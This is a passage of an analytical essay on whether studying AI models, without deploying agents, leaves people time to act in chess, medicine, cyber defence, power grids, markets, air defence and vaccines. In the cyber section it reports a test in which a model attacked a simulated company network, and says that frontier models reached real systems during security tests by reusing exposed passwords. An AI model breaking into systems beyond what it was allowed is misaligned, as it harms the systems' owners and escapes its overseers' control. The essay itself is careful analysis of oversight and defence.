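Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set may have been easier, since the puzzles varied in difficulty and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies.

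The concepts tend to break rules that chess players learn early. In one line, White provokes a small pawn move and four moves later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces. The sacrifice works only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster who trained on this concept found none of its four plans before training and two of four afterwards.

The six years between AlphaZero's appearance in 2017 and the teaching study in 2023 overstate how long people needed to learn these lessons, because few people were working on the problem and nobody was in a hurry. But the grandmasters' time was scarce, and each puzzle took so much thought that the researchers limited every player to a few concepts. A model may hold thousands of concepts, and few people are good enough to learn the hardest ones.

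Two medical projects, by contrast, are waiting for experiments, which largely fits the original argument. Once Goodfire's researchers had traced most of the Alzheimer's diagnosis to the length of DNA fragments, the idea was easy to understand. The marker still has to be tested on far more than 25 people, and that takes as long as any other medical study. Holland and colleagues found far more links between concepts and diseases than doctors could test in trials.

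Learning time could also fall. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano conjectures that every surprising thing a computation does has a good explanation. In his talk *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026), he argued from the history of mathematics that such explanations may also be efficient to find, and named complex behaviour in neural networks as the most important case for AI safety. If he is right, researchers could automate much of the search for explanations. People would still have to read the explanations, which can be long when the subject is complicated.

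### Slow experiments and harmless delay

A research task can wait for human understanding if the experiments take longer than the understanding, or if delay does little harm. Often only one of these is true. In a drug programme today, the experiments are slower than the understanding, but patients die while the programme runs. With most theorems, understanding takes nearly all the time, but hardly anyone is worse off if it takes another year.

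Understanding may be worth a delay even when the delay does harm. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year for ten years, until a better one replaces it, and that one candidate in ten works (again, the numbers are invented). A team that does not wait can expect to save a tenth of 100,000 lives, or 10,000. If the team first spends six months studying its model, a drug that works saves only 95,000. The study still saves more lives on average if it raises the chance of success from 10 per cent to more than about 10.5 per cent by helping the team choose better candidates.

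Faster science makes understanding a third of the programme, and it also raises the benefit that understanding must bring to justify the delay. If a better drug arrives after one year instead of ten, six months of study use up half of the drug's useful life, and the chance of success would have to double to 20 per cent to make up for it. Before long, the best use of microscope AI in medicine may be to study general mechanisms ahead of time, so that the knowledge is ready when researchers need it for a particular drug.

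Some mathematics is urgent as well. If somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem that an encryption method relies on, everyone who uses that method is exposed as soon as an attacker learns the technique, even if the attacker does not know why it works.

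## Cyber defence: how fast attacks move and which step is slow

A computer network is a harder test for microscope AI than a laboratory, because somebody is trying to break in and the decisive part of an attack may last only minutes. But much of the work of defence happens before or after those minutes. It has six stages with different time budgets:

1. **Finding flaws in software.** Defenders have until an attacker finds the same flaw, which may take years or may already have happened.
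2. **Writing a fix.** The time runs out when somebody has turned the flaw into a working attack.
3. **Installing the fix.** The deadline is the same, but every organisation that uses the software has to meet it separately.
4. **Noticing an intrusion.** Defenders need to see the intruder while there is still something left to protect.
5. **Containing it.** They have to cut the intruder off before the attack spreads from the first machine to the important ones.
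6. **Recovering.** The budget is however long the organisation can manage without its systems.

An organisation can be slow at some of these steps and still be safe. For example, if it installs a fix before anyone attacks, it doesn't matter how long it would have taken to notice an intruder.

### Worms that spread in minutes

The fastest attacks on record are more than 20 years old. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next without human help, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and they counted about 75,000 infected machines in total. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would have taken about 140 seconds at that rate.

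In fact it took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. One reason is common to all worms that pick their targets at random. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β is the rate at which each infected machine finds vulnerable ones, the infection grows by

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

At first almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once half are infected, half of the worm's hits land on machines it has already infected, which slows growth. The other reason growth slowed was specific to Slammer. After about three minutes its copies were probing 55 million addresses a second, and this traffic filled the network links the worm needed to spread.

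The traffic also did most of the damage. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. According to *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a journal article by the same team, the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Washington State failed too.

Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many had blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used. This relieved the network but did not limit the infection, because the worm had reached nearly all its victims before the first operator acted. To limit the worm to 750 machines, or 1 per cent of its victims, operators everywhere would have had to block it within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

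In *Internet Quarantine*, published the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how fast a defence has to be. They modelled a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines over 14 hours in 2001, and looked for the longest reaction time that would keep it to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day. The reaction time included detecting the worm, telling every network about it and starting to block it. Networks had 20 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines, and two hours if they blocked the worm's content, because a single description of the content stops every copy. Against a worm that probed 100 times as fast, even content blocking had to start within two minutes.

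Those figures assume that every network takes part. When only the 100 largest internet providers took part, they covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still infected at least 18 per cent of those machines through the remaining routes, however fast the providers reacted.

The researchers studied containment because they thought machines could do it alone. Recognising a worm is much easier than understanding it or the flaw it exploits, and people take days to write a fix. This counts against microscope AI during an outbreak, since the response that works soonest requires the least understanding. That response does not require a general AI agent either, because people can design and test the blocking system years ahead, and it then only has to identify the pattern to block.

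### Months of notice before a ten-minute attack

Fixes for the flaws behind these outbreaks were available months before the attacks. In July 2002, a researcher discovered the flaw behind Slammer, and Microsoft released a fix before the flaw became public, so administrators had about six months to install it. WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017, about two months after Microsoft released the fix on 14 March.

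In both cases, defenders had very little time to react once the worm began to spread, though they had known about the flaw long before. Machines with the fix were immune however fast the worm spread. A better understanding of the flaw would not have saved the others, since Microsoft's engineers already understood it well enough to repair it. The slow step was installing the fix. Even while Code Red was in the news, it took 16 days for most of the affected machines to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

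Worms that exploit a flaw with a known fix are the best case for preparation. We can't learn from them what happens if the attacker finds the flaw first, or if defenders get hours of notice instead of months.

### Shorter notice and faster intruders

Defenders now have less warning before attackers exploit a flaw. For example, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"* (Palmer, 2026) reports that attackers exploited React2Shell, a recent flaw in widely used web software, within hours.

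Averages are less reliable. *Frontier AI Just Made the Race to Patch Vulns That Much Harder*, a post on a security vendor's site, predicts that the mean time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first exploitation will fall from one week to one minute within a year. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of AI*, on the same site, predicts a fall to one day within that year and to one minute the year after. The second post infers from the one-minute mean that half of all exploits will then happen in less than a minute, but that would be true of a median, not a mean. If analysts count exploitation before disclosure as negative time, a flaw exploited ten days before disclosure and another exploited ten days after give a mean of zero, although defenders had ten days to deal with the second.

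The trend matters even if the forecasts are poor, because installing fixes is still slow. According to the first post, IT teams need nearly a week or longer to test and install critical fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that changing a single firewall rule can take weeks or months in organisations with complex networks.

AI may also lengthen the queue. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Suppose 100 urgent updates arrive each month and a team can test and install 60. After six months, 240 are waiting and a new one will take four months to reach the front of the queue, so it would hardly matter whether it took a week or an hour to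 write.

The usual measure of an intruder's speed after entry is breakout time, the interval between entering a first machine and reaching another or gaining greater privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal attacks at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It also reported data theft within four minutes. Manila Bulletin's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 warns cyberattacks now move at machine speed* (2026) gives a longer time from entry to data theft, "as little as 72 minutes", from Palo Alto Networks, another vendor. The two companies, which both sell protection against fast attacks, investigate different cases, so their extremes need not match.

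The average breakout time of 29 minutes also leaves out attackers whom the defence stops on the first machine, so it describes only those who were at least partly successful. It is still useful for planning, because those are the attackers who do the harm.

### The case that people are now too slow

According to Palmer's report, Joe Slowik, who works on security alerts at the company Dataminr, told a conference in June 2026 that security processes which depend on a human can no longer keep up with attackers, and that human-only solutions are "doomed to fail". A team without AI might have needed days to write a report on React2Shell. He wants AI agents to collect what is known about a flaw, find the parts of the network most exposed to it and suggest how to protect them.

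Other practitioners agree about the speed of attacks. In *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, Nichols (2026) warns against relying entirely on human-paced reviews. Nichols runs the security business at Elastic, which sells cyber defence software. John Eccleshare, head of security at the betting company bet365, has no such product to sell. In *Agentic AI will Supercharge Cyber Threats. But Not the Way You Think* (Eccleshare, 2026), he also argues that the danger is how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities, and plays down new kinds of attack.

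Slowik's slogan is stronger than his position, since he expects people to keep making the decisions, with help from AI. He mainly wants to shorten the time it takes to learn about each new flaw. An actor that only studied its models would have to do that research by hand or with ordinary search tools, and would lose days. Once the research was done, though, it would decide no more slowly than the team Slowik describes.

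The British government plans to go further, with a national scheme in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene, according to Computer Weekly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a summary of joint work with the NCSC, describes uses for AI in hardening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and responding automatically.

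However, Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's own technology chiefs, thinks defenders are not ready for the last of these. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, he starts from a saying by the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the rest of the argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in either works or fails, but a defender's AI often gets no such signal. The defender's AI also acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad fix or firewall rule can shut down a business just as an intruder could. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

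Operators could safely block Slammer's traffic, for example, because hardly anything important used the same channel. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had spread through an essential service, such as the web, blocking that service might have done more harm than the worm did.

Chismon and Slowik can both be right. People may be too slow to contain an intruder, and AI agents may still be too unreliable to replace them. If so, defenders need a way to respond that relies on neither, at least for now.

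### Hutchins's answer: old speed, old remedies

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, believes that this third kind has existed for years. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he argues that attacks moved at machine speed long before AI, and that protections set up beforehand stop them without AI.

Past attacks support the first part of Hutchins's argument. The Morris worm infected about 10 per cent of the internet within a day in 1988. WannaCry reached between 3 million and 16 million computers, although it locked the files on only a few hundred thousand. An empty server connected to the internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts each day. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins calculates that the leading ones would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process a text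 as long as his article.

Hutchins also uses CrowdStrike's figures to dispute the conclusion that vendors draw from them. Breakout times were already falling in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CrowdStrike has offered little evidence that AI caused the later decline. Criminals could have automated much more of their work with simple scripts, and he thinks they haven't because they already succeed often enough.

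His most useful point is about the slow step. In many organisations, an alert first goes to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the network. The team checks the alert and declares an incident, and then other departments discuss what to do. The whole process can take days, and AI that reads alerts speeds up only the first part. If checking takes 20 minutes and removing the intruder takes 30, an AI that checks instantly reduces the total from 50 minutes to 30, which is still too slow to stop an attacker who needs 29.

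Hutchins would remove the discussion instead. Some alerts, such as those for software that copies stored passwords, are rarely false. He wants such an alert to cut the machine off from the network and lock the affected accounts at once, which most security products can already do. He argues that people can investigate afterwards and reconnect the machine if it was a false alarm, but they can't undo a ransomware attack.

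Chismon's worry about live systems still applies, though less to some machines than to others. His framework for judging automation asks how far an action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. A rough calculation shows why the answers differ. If isolating a machine by mistake costs C and failing to isolate it during a real attack costs L, isolation is worthwhile when the chance p that the alert is real satisfies

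p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an attack costs £1 million, isolating one person's laptop by mistake costs £100, and isolating the system that takes all the company's orders by mistake costs £200,000. Isolating the laptop is worth doing even if only one alert in 10,000 is real, but isolating the order system is worth doing only if the alert has more than a one-in-six chance of being real. Staff can work out these thresholds long before an attack, so isolation can be a prepared response.

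The best protections work without anyone having to react. Hutchins recommends storing passwords where an intruder on the machine cannot reach them, giving every machine a different administrator password, and blocking unnecessary connections between machines. An intruder who gets into a machine protected this way gains little, whether the attack takes 27 seconds or a month.

### Flaws nobody knew of

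An attacker who exploits a flaw that nobody else knows about still has to take further steps on a network the defender controls to reach anything valuable. Hutchins argues that defenders can detect those steps even if they couldn't have foreseen the initial break-in.

This is a good answer for an attack on a company's internal network, where the valuable machines are several steps from the entrance. It is weaker in two other cases:

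- **The first step is enough.** If the flaw is in a server that faces the internet and holds the customer records, the intruder has already reached them. Slammer caused its damage just by spreading.
- **The flaw is in the protection.** The tools that isolate machines and guard passwords are software too. An attacker with an unknown flaw in one of them may be able to switch it off before it raises an alert.

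Detection also depends on the intruder behaving in a way somebody has described. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and reads only what the password's owner is allowed to read leaves little to detect. Hutchins would limit what each account can reach, which reduces the loss but does not help detect the intruder.

Hutchins's evidence about AI attackers is likely to become outdated first. He cites a test in which AISI had Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that many then considered the best at attacks, attack a simulated company network. Although the network was undefended, the model took it over completely in only three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Hutchins estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, for which a criminal could hire several people. But the model's results were still improving at the largest budget AISI tried, and later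 models start from a higher level.

News from the rest of the year supports some of his claims and undermines others. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better routine security would have stopped many of those break-ins, but they also show that AI agents can get into real networks. As of late September, there had been no rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes.

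The NCSC's tone then became more urgent. In November it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which gives advice on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks" (NCSC, 2026). The title is consistent with Hutchins's view that the weaknesses are old and his opponents' view that AI makes attacks faster. In December, the NCSC's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Hutchins had already written that if attackers adopted sophisticated AI on a large scale, he would expect AI-run security teams to fail as well, which made preparation all the more important.

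The larger problem with Hutchins's argument is that many organisations don't do what would work. By his own account, many firms buy monitoring as a substitute for secure systems, install products with the default rules and leave stolen passwords active because changing them would be inconvenient. These habits have lasted through decades of attacks, and organisations that have them are exposed to fast attackers even if he is entirely right about the remedy.

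### What each stage needs

For an actor that studies its models without deploying them, the six stages look quite different:

| Stage | What people could learn from a model | What ordinary automation can do | Where a running AI system seems necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Patterns that signal a flaw | Scan all code for them | Searching as widely as an attacker's AI |
| Writing fixes | Why a flaw arises | Test each fix | Writing very many fixes quickly |
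| Installing fixes | Almost nothing | Update machines without waiting for staff | Nowhere obvious |
| Noticing intrusions | Signs of an intruder | Watch for them constantly | Recognising signs nobody has described |
| Containing intrusions | When isolation is worthwhile | Isolate machines within seconds | Tracing an intruder across many machines |
| Recovering | Little | Restore copies of data | Nowhere obvious |

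The first stage allows the most time for study. Researchers could examine a model trained on code, work out which features it associates with flaws and build them into an ordinary scanner. Hutchins gives some reason to think this is possible. He says AI models find new flaws by looking for variations on insecure patterns that people have documented over about 50 years. But if the models did only this, existing scanners should have found most of those flaws already. Some of the models' skill probably lies in judging how a pattern behaves in a particular program, which is harder to turn into a rule.

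An attacker can simply run the model. Any flaw that the attacker's model finds and the defender's scanner misses is a possible way in, so the defender needs to search about as widely as the attacker does. That search requires many small judgements, the kind of work for which Hubinger ruled out microscope AI. Verified software would avoid much of the search, but most organisations run a lot of unverified software.

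AI systems in operation are already fast at the first two stages. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a fix. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11 of them.

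Like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, these systems are agents. An actor worried about agents might make its first exception for these systems, because people can read each fix before it reaches a live system. That review would then limit the pace. If each fix took an hour to review, 1,000 fixes would take one engineer about six months of full-time work. A tired reviewer could also easily miss a hidden weakness in a fix.

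Writing fixes faster has a limited effect because installation is the slow step. Suppose people take three days to write a fix and six days to test and install it. An AI that writes the fix in 45 minutes shortens the process from nine days to about six. Automatic updates would shorten it much further, and they need no AI. The obstacles are old equipment, fear that an update will break something, and staff who are still busy with the previous update. An actor that refuses to deploy AI agents is at a disadvantage here only if its rivals use them to test updates.

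The fourth stage may be the best place for microscope AI. People could study a model trained on records of network traffic, learn which combinations of events precede a theft, and write these as rules that run constantly. They would have to relearn the rules when attackers changed their methods. Hutchins notes that the security industry has used machine learning to automate tasks for more than a decade. Many defenders therefore already accept running models at this stage. A strict user of microscope AI would have to replace those models with rules that people understand, and would probably detect less.

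Containment is easy when a reliable alert points to one machine, because an ordinary program can isolate it faster than any language model could read the alert. It is harder if the intruder has already moved to other machines or accounts. Somebody then has to find out which ones the intruder controls, and people can rarely do that in 29 minutes. Cutting off the wrong ones harms the organisation without stopping the attack. Hutchins thinks defending AI has a much harder job here than attacking AI, because it has to take in far more information and also account for false alarms, the law and keeping services running.

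Defenders can try to give people more time. Cisco, which sells network equipment, recommends boundaries inside the network to slow attackers down until defensive AI is fast enough to keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that defenders should layer the boundaries so that an attacker has to cross all of them. If each takes 29 minutes to cross, five boundaries delay an intruder by almost two and a half hours, perhaps long enough for people to trace the attack. If each takes 27 seconds, the total delay is only two and a quarter minutes. Whether people can handle the hard part of containment therefore depends on how well the boundaries slow a fast attacker. If they don't slow the attacker enough, the defender seems to need an AI system that can trace the intruder and act, although Chismon doubts that such systems are ready.

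Recovery is slow whoever does it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to assume that an attacker will get in, and to prepare a response plan and ways of recovering their data. Backups that an intruder cannot reach are useful however fast the attack was. An organisation with good backups can let people take days over the repair, provided it first changes every password the intruder might have stolen, since the intruder could otherwise get straight back in.

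## Crises in power grids, markets, air defence and epidemics

The time people have to respond to a crisis varies widely. A power grid can collapse in half a minute, while a vaccine that takes most of a year to develop can still save millions of lives. The important questions in each case are what acts before people can decide and whether anyone understood it beforehand. Grids and epidemics usually involve no opponent who studies the defence, so prepared responses should work better there than against hackers.

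### How a grid protects itself from a shortage

A grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. Europe's generators turn in step, at a rate that gives the current a frequency of 50 hertz. If a large power station fails, the others have to carry its load, which slows them down, and the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the grid's full output. With a tenth of generation missing and H at 4 seconds, the frequency drops by 0.625 hertz a second. It would go from 50 to 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds if nothing reacted, which is too fast for anyone in a control room.

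Grid operators therefore rely on automatic load shedding. Relays around the country measure the frequency and cut off groups of customers in steps until demand matches supply again. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires countries on the continental grid to cut 5 per cent of their load at 49 hertz and to reach a total of 45 per cent, in at least six steps, by 48 hertz. A country could, for example, cut 5 per cent first and then 8 per cent at each of five lower frequencies. The steps matter because cutting off too many customers at once would push the frequency too high.

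Engineers worked out these numbers long before they needed them. *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that ordinary reserves handle the range from 50 to 49 hertz. Generators can keep running below 48 hertz, down to about 47.5. The engineers simulated the existing disconnection plans and 15 alternatives against sudden losses of 1 to 60 per cent of generation. The existing plans disconnected too much demand after small losses and too little after losses of 30 to 40 per cent.

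They also checked their model against a real emergency. On 4 November 2006 the continental European grid split, leaving its western part about 9 gigawatts short of the 190 it was using. The low frequency then caused another 11 gigawatts of generation to disconnect. Relays shed enough load to stop the frequency falling at about 49 hertz, and western Europe avoided a general blackout. The relays did not need to identify the cause, because cutting demand helps in any shortage of generation.

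### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The same protection failed in Spain and Portugal in 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two from unaffected grid operators. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

The emergency began with high voltage. Parts of a grid exchange reactive power, energy that moves back and forth with each cycle of the current and does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it on the morning of the blackout, so the grid lost some of its protection against high voltage whenever one disconnected.

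In the half hour before the collapse, the flow of power across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and switching lines back on. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. At 12:32 the main 400-kilovolt network was still below 420 kilovolts. The table combines the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with details from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

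| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; small generators disconnect or reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
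| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the system collapses |

The grid collapsed just 27 seconds after the trip near Granada. Load shedding worked exactly as designed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers does not lower the voltage and may raise it, because the lines then carry less power. The 2014 study had listed high voltage among the dangers of load shedding, but its simulations did not include the effect of voltage on demand.

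Slowing the fall in frequency would not have been enough either. The experts simulated a grid with much more inertia, the stored energy that H measures, and found that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes their conclusion that the key failure was ineffective voltage control.

Other automatic protections made the collapse worse. Generators disconnect at high voltage to save their own equipment, but this leaves the rest of the grid with less voltage control. The experts found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The transformer near Granada tripped while its 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, inside the normal European range of 380 to 420. Spain also let its grid run at up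 to 435 kilovolts, the highest level at which some plants were required to stay connected. Each plant's protection was simple enough to understand, but nobody had made sure that thousands of them would work together.

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 operators had connected about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings lowered the voltage. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists switching reactors among the actions that people have to take by hand. Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first big trip, which was not enough time.

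The final report recommends switching the reactors automatically. The rule could be very simple, such as connecting another reactor when the voltage stays above a set level for two seconds. The experts' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The recommended solutions are ready to use, according to ENTSO-E's summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

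People also had hours to notice that the grid was vulnerable. The evening before, a power station in Andalusia became unavailable. Another station replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish operator judged that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. From about 10:30 the voltage varied widely, and in one area it came close to 435 kilovolts. Microscope AI could help at this stage. People could study a model trained on grid records to learn which conditions come before a rapid rise in voltage, and keep another power station running when they see those conditions.

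ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind, but Power Magazine reports that its root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 failure in south-eastern Europe. The defence plans did not cover this danger, though engineers could have prepared for it.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets, investigated jointly, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their findings.

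A fund manager had set a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Over the same period, sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while buyers who wanted to keep them bought only about 50,000. Fast trading programs passed many of the rest back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

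At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds, a response prepared in advance for when the next trades would move the price too far. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, interest in buying had grown, and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling. It probably helped because it stopped the programs from reacting to one another and gave new buy orders time to arrive. The regulators had only one crash to study, so they couldn't compare it with what would have happened without the pause. But the timing fits this explanation, and the rule's designers didn't have to foresee a large selling program for the pause to work.

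Other pauses may have done harm. A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop after a sharp fall so that staff could assess the market, and when these programs all stopped, buyers disappeared. Some shares sold for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in volatile shares while other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made the crisis worse.

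The SEC responded with a rule that makes all US exchanges stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). This gives people some time. The SEC approved the rule in June, a few weeks after the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and over three months before the agencies' final report. It could introduce a useful safeguard before it fully understood the crash, because a short pause does little harm and doesn't depend on the cause.

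### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no such safeguard on its own trading. On 1 August 2012 it began using new code that its staff had installed incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill.

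By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* says that Knight's system sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technical team looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the losses worse.

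An AI trading agent could fail in the same way as Knight's program, which was not AI. Forty-five minutes would pass ONR's 30-minute test for relying on people, but Knight was losing money from the first minute and had no adequate written procedure for such an emergency.

A simple rule would have prevented most of the loss. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk monitor was not connected to the system that sent orders, so the orders continued after the firm passed its capital limits. At the average rate of loss, an automatic stop after two minutes would have limited the total to around $20 million. A better-informed person could have done almost as well by switching the system off before trying to understand the fault.

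### Automatic fire against missiles

A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in less than 30 seconds. An operator might just have time to judge one such missile, but if ten arrive together, the operator has less than three seconds for each.

The US rules on autonomous weapons make an exception for these situations. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, doesn't require the special approval from senior officials that other autonomous weapons need when a weapon defends staffed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may select and engage targets itself under human supervision, but it may not select people as targets, and its operators must be able to stop it. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the exception and extends it to the defence of uncrewed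 vehicles and vessels.

That version may soon be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, to keep up with AI. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since, so it is unclear whether the exception has changed. Senator Gallego's office asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing US troops in friendly fire.

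The Patriot air-defence system showed that danger in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification equipment was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired because they believed they were under attack. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the air traffic had not arrived. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

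In this case a person made the final decision, but had little information beyond the computer's classification. Automation had more control in the F/A-18 case. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how officers ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced only nine missile attacks, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system mistook one mission in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and 1,000 friendly missions, the same error rate would probably cause no false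 alarms.

Patriot's designers understood how it classified targets, but they had a different kind of war in mind. Commanders could see this days in advance. They could have reserved automatic fire for large attacks and required a second source of information before firing at a single target. The board recommended more human control when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. This does not remove the time limit, since a crew that waits may be hit by a real missile, but better information would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado make much better use of the minute it had.

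### Two days to design a vaccine and eleven months to test it

An epidemic leaves more time to respond than a missile does, though people die while it lasts. The table shows how the time was spent in developing the Covid-19 vaccine made by the US company Moderna. It counts days from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
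| 2 | 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design |
| 27 | 7 February | First batch for trials finished |
| 65 | 16 March | First volunteer vaccinated |
| 198 | 27 July | Large trial begins |
| 310 | 16 November | First results on how well it works |
| 342 | 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Testing took most of the rest. Researchers enrolled about 30,000 volunteers in the large trial, gave half of them a placebo, and had to wait until enough caught the virus to compare the groups. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. Meanwhile, factories expanded production at the risk of having to discard the doses.

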